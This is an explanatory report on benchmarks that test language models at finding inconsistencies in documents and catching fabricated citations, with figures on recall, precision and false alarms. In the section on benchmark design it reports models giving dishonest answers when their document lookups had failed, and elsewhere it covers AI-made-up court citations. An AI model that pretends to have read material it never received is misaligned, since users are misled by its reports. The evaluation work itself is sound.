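GPT-5 had the highest recall in the original study, at 64 percent. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), by the same team, adds results for newer models, including GPT-5.5, which reached 76 percent.

| Documents | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 recall | GPT-5.5 recall |
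|---|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% | 92% |
| Credit reports on planned bond sales | 12,000 | 67% | 83% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% | 84% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 63% |
| Local government bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 60% |

Both models did worst on the two longest types of document, but length isn't the only cause. Both found slightly more errors in the company filings than in the credit reports, even though the filings are about five times as long. Lovering and colleagues found that, after allowing for the type of document and error, recall for the two best models in the original study fell by 2.6 percentage points with every additional 10,000 tokens. This is a correlation across different documents. To measure the effect of length itself, a benchmark builder would have to plant the same error in short and long versions of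 one document.

The figure also gives a rough check on the batch experiment. If an eighth paper adds 13,000 tokens, it should lower recall by three or four points, but the drop between the batch of seven and the batches of eight was 69 points. FIND measures single documents, not batches, but the difference is large enough to make failed access the more likely explanation.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Lovering and colleagues tested models on 45 financial reports in which analysts had found mistakes, mostly wrong sums in long tables. The highest recall scores were only 7 to 11 percent.

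### Reports that match no planted error

GPT-5 reported an average of 3.2 inconsistencies per FIND document, although only one was planted in each. If every report that didn't match the planted inconsistency were false, GPT-5's precision would be about 20 percent.

Many of the reports that matched no planted inconsistency were still correct, because the original documents already contained mistakes. Financial experts graded GPT-5's unmatched reports on 125 of the documents and judged 52.5 percent to be real inconsistencies. They judged another 14 percent to be useful though not strictly inconsistencies, for example because they pointed out confusing text. In 50 computational linguistics papers with nothing planted, two of the benchmark's creators accepted 136 of 196 reports.

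Let *P* be the precision according to the record of planted errors, and *g* the share of unmatched reports that turn out to be real. The corrected precision is

*P* + (1 − *P*)*g*.

For GPT-5 on FIND, this is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.525, or about 62 percent. Both calculations use the same model output, so two-thirds of the correct findings would have counted as fabrications if nobody had read them.

The corrected figure is uncertain too, because the financial experts agreed on only 58.8 percent of the reports before discussing their decisions. If a policy promised customers notice "within 48 hours" in one section and "promptly" in another, for example, one expert might see a contradiction and another a summary.

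### SPOT and errors found after publication

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark that uses errors already in published papers. It includes 83 papers with 91 errors, such as faulty proofs and duplicated images, that the papers' authors had admitted and that had led to a correction or retraction. A model's report of an error counts as correct only if it gives the right location and a judge model confirms that it describes the same error.

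OpenAI's o3 had the best results of ten models, with a recall of 21.1 percent and a precision of 6.1 percent. At these rates, it reported about 315 errors, 19 of which matched a known error. Son and colleagues counted the other 300 or so as false. If half of those were real errors, o3's precision would be about 53 percent.

The paper supports its rule with two case studies. Experts read the reports that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made on a mathematics paper and a materials science paper, and found only one real error that wasn't in the answer key, a surface area given in the wrong units. This suggests that fewer of o3's unmatched reports were real than of GPT-5's on FIND. But two papers are too few to establish this for all 83, so 6.1 percent should be treated as a minimum.

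The case studies also show that a report can be false without containing invented text. For example, o3 wrongly flagged a contradiction in the materials paper between a recommended acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the later use of 0.2 M. Both figures are in the paper, but one describes the final mixture and the other the acid before mixing. Searching the paper for the figures would therefore not reveal the error.

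Recall has risen since those tests. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports results on 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them, and Google's review tool, which does more work on each paper, found 89.7 percent. Mathematical errors were already o3's strongest category, so these results don't apply to the whole benchmark. The SPOT papers date from 2024 or later, and newer models may have been trained on some of the retraction notices.

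High recall can also come with many comments to check. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers and found 71 planted errors, so about 440 comments matched no planted error. With its reasoning setting off, it made 704 comments and found 66 errors. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were correct, so they could be useful criticism, inventions or a mixture. A company that reviewed policies this way would have about 50 comments to check per document.

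### Planted discrepancies in contracts

CLAUSE is a much larger test set for contracts. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, used a Gemini model to plant about 24,000 discrepancies in more than 7,500 contract files from CUAD and ContractNLI, another public collection. Five of the ten categories of discrepancy are conflicts within the contract, such as two incompatible notice periods, and the other five are conflicts with the law. Gemini also checked the planted discrepancies, and three language-technology researchers approved 98.58 percent of a large sample. One legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, but lawyers didn't check the individual discrepancies.

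In the simplest task, the model answers yes or no to whether a contract contains a discrepancy. For planted legal ambiguities in CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 91.8 percent, a precision of 48.7 percent and an accuracy of 48.1 percent. These scores imply that about half the contracts were unaltered, and that the model answered "yes" for about 95 percent of those. It answered "yes" slightly less often for contracts with a planted ambiguity, so its high recall is not evidence that it can detect them. None of the four models tested exceeded 56 percent accuracy in any category.

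Some of the unaltered contracts may contain discrepancies of their own, as the FIND documents did. If a model answers only "yes", a grader can't tell whether it found a real discrepancy or invented one.

A harder task requires the model to quote each discrepancy and explain it. A quotation counts as a match if it shares even one sentence with the planted passage, which favours models that quote long passages. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the models miss fewer planted discrepancies but also report more passages that matched none of them. Roy Choudhury and colleagues treat the extra reports as false positives without having anyone read them. The newest model they tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the scores are weak evidence about 2026 models.

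### What a benchmark should vary and report

Larger batches usually contain more text, as they did in RIKER, so a test has to vary the number of documents and their length separately. It also has to confirm that the model received the documents.

| Factor | What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 1, 8 and 48 documents, with the total length held constant in some tests | Documents per request, and whether each batch had a new conversation |
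| Document length | Short and long versions with the same error at the start, middle or end | Recall by length and position, and any text cut to fit the model's limit |
| Access | Text in the prompt, working links and links that fail | Share of documents that reached the model complete |

A benchmark can also give the model a way to report failed access. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, and the share of dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. Every lookup in their test had failed, so they couldn't measure how often a model writes "FAILED" when it has the information. A batch with both working and broken links would measure those false reports as well as dishonest answers.

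Someone also has to read a random sample of the unmatched reports and sort them into real errors, misreadings and invented text. A sample of 100 reports would give the share of real errors to within about ten percentage points. Benchmark builders can supplement this check with documents generated from a database. They can make these documents consistent from the start and so treat nearly every reported contradiction as false.

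The results should include the number of false reports per document as well as precision, because precision depends on how many errors the builder planted. Suppose a model finds half of the planted errors and makes two false reports per document. With one planted error per document, its precision is 20 percent. With ten, it is 71 percent, although the reader still has two false reports per document to deal with.

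## Catching fabricated citations already in a document

Citation checking means finding a document's false citations to outside sources, such as a legal brief's citation to a case that no court decided. To do this, a model needs the cited sources or at least a reliable list of the ones that exist.

### Fabricated citations in courts and journals

In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Since then, courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, takes this count from a database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The count leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed.

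Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, which holds published journal articles. They searched for each cited title in large databases and measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 percent of references in bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent in arXiv and 1.91 percent in SSRN. If those trends continued through December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

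This method estimates how many references are fabricated but doesn't identify which of the unmatched ones are. It also misses real papers cited with the wrong authors or for claims they don't support. The fabrications are spread thinly over many papers, so rejecting a few obviously bad papers would not remove most of them. Peer review doesn't remove most of them either. When Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, 85.3 percent of the fabricated references were still there.

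### How LePhantomCite plants false citations

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) introduces LePhantomCite, a benchmark that tests whether models can catch false legal citations. Its 1,300 entries contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false. A thousand entries are excerpts from 245 briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted false citations in half of these excerpts. The other 300 entries are language models' statements of what a case decided, taken from an earlier study. The researchers checked each statement by hand and found 42 accurate.

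A US case citation has several parts that can be wrong. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767", the case begins on page 762 of volume 997 of F.2d, a series of law reports, and the cited passage is on page 767.

| Error | How it was created | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | An invented series of law reports with random numbers | 158 |
| Wrong case name | One real case's name with another's volume and page | 189 |
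| Wrong page | An earlier page of the same case | 177 |
| Altered quotation | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 167 |
| Misdescribed content | A changed account of what the case decided, or a model's own false account | 416 |

A brief often cites the same case several times. If the researchers had changed only one mention of *Cinel v. Connick* to *Boone v. Vinson*, a model could have noticed the mismatch without looking anything up. So for non-existent cases and wrong names, they made the same replacement throughout the brief.

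Some of the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. A model that has learned the names of the law reports can reject "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" without a search, because no such series exists. In a separate test, a ChatGPT model gave a made-up case the volume and page of a real one, which is harder to spot. The altered quotations are hard to notice but do little harm. One changes "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions", which misquotes the court without changing its meaning.

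### Recall and false alarms in LePhantomCite

Liu and colleagues tested five models on 390 of the entries, first without tools and then with tools for searching the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Claude Opus 4.8 with search tools. The table shows each system's recall for false citations and the precision of its flags.

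| Model | Recall without tools | Recall with tools | Precision without tools | Precision with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Not tested | 62.8% | Not tested | 76.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 55.1% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 12.0% |

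Tools raised every model's recall but lowered precision for three of the five. The scores imply that GPT-5 with tools caught 265 of 314 false citations and raised about 385 false alarms, or roughly one per entry. Claude Code caught about 197, with about 60 false alarms. A court clerk with little time might prefer Claude Code, even though it missed more false citations.

The researchers break down recall by type of error only for the runs with tools, so the results don't show which errors the tools helped most with.

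| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.9% |
| Wrong case name | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | 84.2% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Misdescribed content | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% | 26.4% |

Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were correct. When the team read its flags, they found 17 mistakes that the lawyers who wrote the briefs had made. One brief cited "Plyer v. Doe" instead of *Plyler v. Doe*, and another quoted a court as writing "so theoretical and broad" when it had written "so abstract and sweeping". The team added these mistakes to the answer key. But they reviewed only the flags about non-existent cases, wrong names and quotations, so some of GPT-5's remaining alarms about pages or content may also be right.

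GPT-5 could take up to 30 steps per entry and reached that limit on 29.5 percent of entries, although the median excerpt has only two citations. Running out of steps accounted for 36.7 percent of its misses. It often used up steps repeating searches that had already failed. The longest brief the team collected has more than 1,000 citations, so checking a whole brief would take far more work than this test required.

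### Fourteen kinds of false reference

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests models on the reference lists of research papers. The benchmark has 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are correct and the rest each have one of 14 kinds of error. The errors fall into three tiers by how much work it would take a person to catch them. The benchmark tests whether the bibliographic details are right, not whether the cited paper supports a claim.

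| Tier | Work needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | One lookup or none | A DOI that leads nowhere, a conference that doesn't exist, a future publication date |
| Medium | Comparing several details | Real authors with an invented title, a real paper credited to the wrong conference |
| Hard | A thorough search or close reading | A title one or two words away from a real one, an invented but realistic paper |

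Most models caught nearly all the easy errors. They had the most trouble with near-miss titles and with author lists swapped between papers, though swapped author lists are only moderately hard for a person to catch. The models differed most in how often they flagged correct references.

| Model | False references caught | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
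| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught almost the same share of false references, but DeepSeek flagged more than four times as many correct ones.

Letting models search databases made the false alarms worse. Kim and colleagues found that models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although real papers are often missing from at least one. They got better results with a rule-based program that settled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model. The version with Sonnet 4.6 caught 99.0 percent of false references and flagged 3.7 percent of correct ones. Because they developed the program alongside the benchmark, they treat these figures as an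 upper bound on the method's performance.

False-alarm rates can also change without warning. Rewording the prompt moved a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 7.2 percent in May 2026 and 15.4 percent in September, probably because the hosted service had changed. GPT-5.1's rate rose to 75.9 percent on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too recent to be in its training data. A journal would need to measure the rate repeatedly on its own recent papers.

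The rates also depend on what counts as a fabrication. A real paper credited to the wrong conference may be a careless mistake, and conferences haven't agreed whether to treat it as a hallucination. If flags on such references count as false accusations, the rule-based program on its own ranks above the combined system.

### Planted errors and real fabrications

In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) present CiteTracer, a checking system, and test it on planted and real fabrications. The planted set has 2,450 references, of which 1,023 are genuine, 1,156 have one wrong detail and 271 are labelled uncertain. The real set has 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences rejected for containing them.

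On the planted set, CiteTracer caught 99.8 percent of the false references and flagged 3.3 percent of the genuine ones as false. GPT-5.5 caught 96.7 percent and flagged 5.9 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 86.9 percent and flagged 2.3 percent. Opus 4.7 had a much higher false-alarm rate in HALLMARK, but HALLMARK used different references and prompts, and on the planted set the model could also answer "uncertain".

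These rates are for references already in a structured format. When CiteTracer read the references from a PDF, its false-alarm rate doubled to 6.8 percent. GPTZero, a commercial checker that accepts only PDFs, flagged 37.2 percent of the genuine references it processed.

The 271 uncertain references show how hard it is to define a false alarm. Of these, 91 use a variant of an author's name, such as "Kate" for "Katherine". The other 180 cite real papers with an invented volume, page range, publisher or location that no database can confirm or contradict. GPT-5.5 labeled 174 of the 271 false, and Li and colleagues scored all 174 answers as wrong. At least 154 of those references did contain an invented detail, though GPT-5.5 had no evidence to prove it.

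CiteTracer labelled 97.1 percent of the real-world fabrications as false and the rest as uncertain. This result doesn't measure how often CiteTracer wrongly flags genuine references, because the real-world set contains none.

Real fabrications may be easier to catch than planted ones. CiteTracer found an average of 2.24 kinds of error in each real fabrication it caught, while each planted one has a single wrong detail. HALLMARK's real examples also usually have several defects. A checker that does badly on planted errors might therefore do better on real ones. But the conferences' organisers had already caught every fabrication in CiteTracer's real set, and the ones they missed may be harder to spot. LePhantomCite's invented law reports, by contrast, make planted fabrications too easy to catch.

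### When the cited source is supplied

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested seven models on *PARCEL*, a benchmark of 3,396 legal claims about decisions by New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025. The models received the full text of a decision, so they didn't have to find the source, and a short claim about it, written like the notes lawyers put in brackets after a citation. They had to decide whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't contain the information. About half the claims contradict the decision, a quarter are supported by it and a quarter are about something it doesn't mention.

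The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97 percent of the time. The researchers had also used it to collect the examples that guided the writing of the test claims, which may have helped it. Across all seven, the models accepted 4.3 percent of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4 percent of the claims about absent content. The table averages the models' individual accuracy scores for each kind of alteration.

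| Alteration | Right answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A changed condition or limit | Contradicted | 97% |
| A reversed outcome | Contradicted | 96% |
| A different person or law from the same decision | Contradicted | 91% |
| The majority's view credited to a dissenting judge, or the reverse | Contradicted | 87% |
| A plausible detail that the decision doesn't give | Not in the decision | 83% |
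| A statement that the court declined to address an argument, which the decision never mentions | Not in the decision | 82% |
| A precedent that the decision doesn't cite | Not in the decision | 74% |

Llama 3.3 70B lowers the last average considerably because it was right about only 24 percent of the uncited precedents, while the other six models average 82.5 percent. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.7 percent of the claims about absent content and 3.4 percent of the contradicted ones, so a model can detect that content is absent nearly as well as it detects contradictions.

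Some of the recorded errors are debatable. One claim describes an appeal over leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. The decision gives only the number of the law the defendant broke, which covers exactly this offence. Demir and Canbaz count the answer "supported" as wrong because the description isn't in the decision. A lawyer checking the citation would probably accept it, although someone with only the decision could not confirm it.

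### Which errors are hardest to catch

Across the benchmarks, non-existent sources are the easiest false citations to catch, at least for models with search tools. One lookup often shows whether a source exists, while catching the other errors usually requires reading the source.

It is less certain which of the harder errors are hardest to catch. In LePhantomCite, GPT-5 caught more altered quotations than misdescribed cases, but GPT-OSS 120B did the reverse. LePhantomCite may also make misdescriptions look easier to catch than they are. More than half of them come from the 300 model-written statements, 86 percent of which are false, so a model that marked every such statement as false would do well without reading any cases.

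GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B had their lowest recall on wrong page numbers, partly because many free copies of court opinions don't show page numbers. A wrong page number is usually less serious than a misdescribed case, since a reader can search the opinion for the right passage.

CourtListener's free Citation Lookup shows whether a cited case exists, but, as Hicks points out, someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the lawyer's point.

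Models also tend to make opposite mistakes in the two tasks. When searching for a source, they often treat a failed search as proof of fabrication and flag too many citations. If they are given the source, they more often accept a false claim than reject a true one. In PARCEL, they rejected only 2.2 percent of the supported claims. A benchmark that tests only one of these tasks could lead a company to guard against the wrong mistake.

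### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a journal uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check 10,000 references, of which 2 percent are false, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. If the model performs as it did in HALLMARK, where it caught 91.6 percent of false references and flagged 16.1 percent of correct ones, it would catch 183 of the 200 false references but also flag 1,578 of the 9,800 correct ones. Only 10.4 percent of the 1,761 flagged references would be false.

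If *d* is the share of false references caught, *f* the share of correct ones flagged and *p* the share that are false, the share of alarms that are right is

*dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

The table shows how this changes with the share of false references.

| Share of references that are false | False references caught | Correct references flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
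| 50% | 4,580 | 805 | 85.1% |
| 25% | 2,290 | 1,208 | 65.5% |
| 2% | 183 | 1,578 | 10.4% |
| 0.39% | 36 | 1,604 | 2.2% |

About a quarter of LePhantomCite's citations are false, so a model would probably have much lower precision on ordinary briefs. The last row uses the rate of 0.39 percent that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. It covers only non-existent titles, so the share of references with any of HALLMARK's errors is probably higher. At 0.39 percent, the model would raise about eight false alarms on a paper with 50 references, and only about one such paper in five would contain a false reference. For half of the alarms to be right, the model could wrongly flag no more than 0.36 percent of correct references.

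A more cautious model doesn't solve the problem. If 2 percent of references were false, about 16 percent of the references Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged would actually be false, and it would miss more than half of the false ones. Kim and colleagues' combined system does better, but at best about 35 percent of the references it flagged would be false.

Low precision can be acceptable if each flag takes only a few seconds to check. But a flag is also an accusation that a named author or lawyer cited something false, so a person should confirm it before anyone acts on it.

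### What a checker can't look up

The briefs that LePhantomCite draws on contained 27,949 distinct citations, and CourtListener had no match for about 10 percent of them. Most of these used reference numbers from Westlaw or Lexis, two subscription databases. The test entries included 132 correct citations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14.

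GPT-5 avoided some false alarms by checking sources other than CourtListener. When CourtListener had no match for *Walters v. Benedict College*, GPT-5 found another court document that cited the same case with the same Westlaw number. It used other sources to confirm 40 of the 132 citations and left 33 undecided. Claude Code often searched for the case itself instead of its reference number. Such a search can confirm that the case exists but not that the number is right.

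Even when a checker finds a case, it may not be able to verify the page reference. Of the opinions the models retrieved, 19.9 percent had no usable text or no page numbers. In one test, GPT-5 found two quotations in a Supreme Court opinion, but the copy had no page numbers, so it correctly left the page reference undecided instead of calling it wrong.

Missing sources also limit recall. Liu and colleagues altered only citations to cases in CourtListener, so a model could always look up the original case. In an ordinary brief, a lawyer can also misdescribe a case available only by subscription. If a checker can't read 10 percent of the cited cases, and misdescriptions are as common among them as among the rest, GPT-5's recall would fall from 83.2 percent to about 75 percent. A better model could recover only part of that loss, by finding copies or descriptions of the cases elsewhere.

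A free database may also fail to show that a later court has overturned a case. Commercial services track this, and the Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, is building a free alternative. The official system for US federal court records charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. In Canada, the free database CanLII covers all the country's courts and is generally complete for decisions after 2001.

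A checker needs a way to report that it couldn't verify a citation, such as CiteTracer's "uncertain" label. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could then check the 33 citations that GPT-5 left undecided. People without a lawyer are more likely to have relied on a chatbot, and they may have no affordable way to check them.
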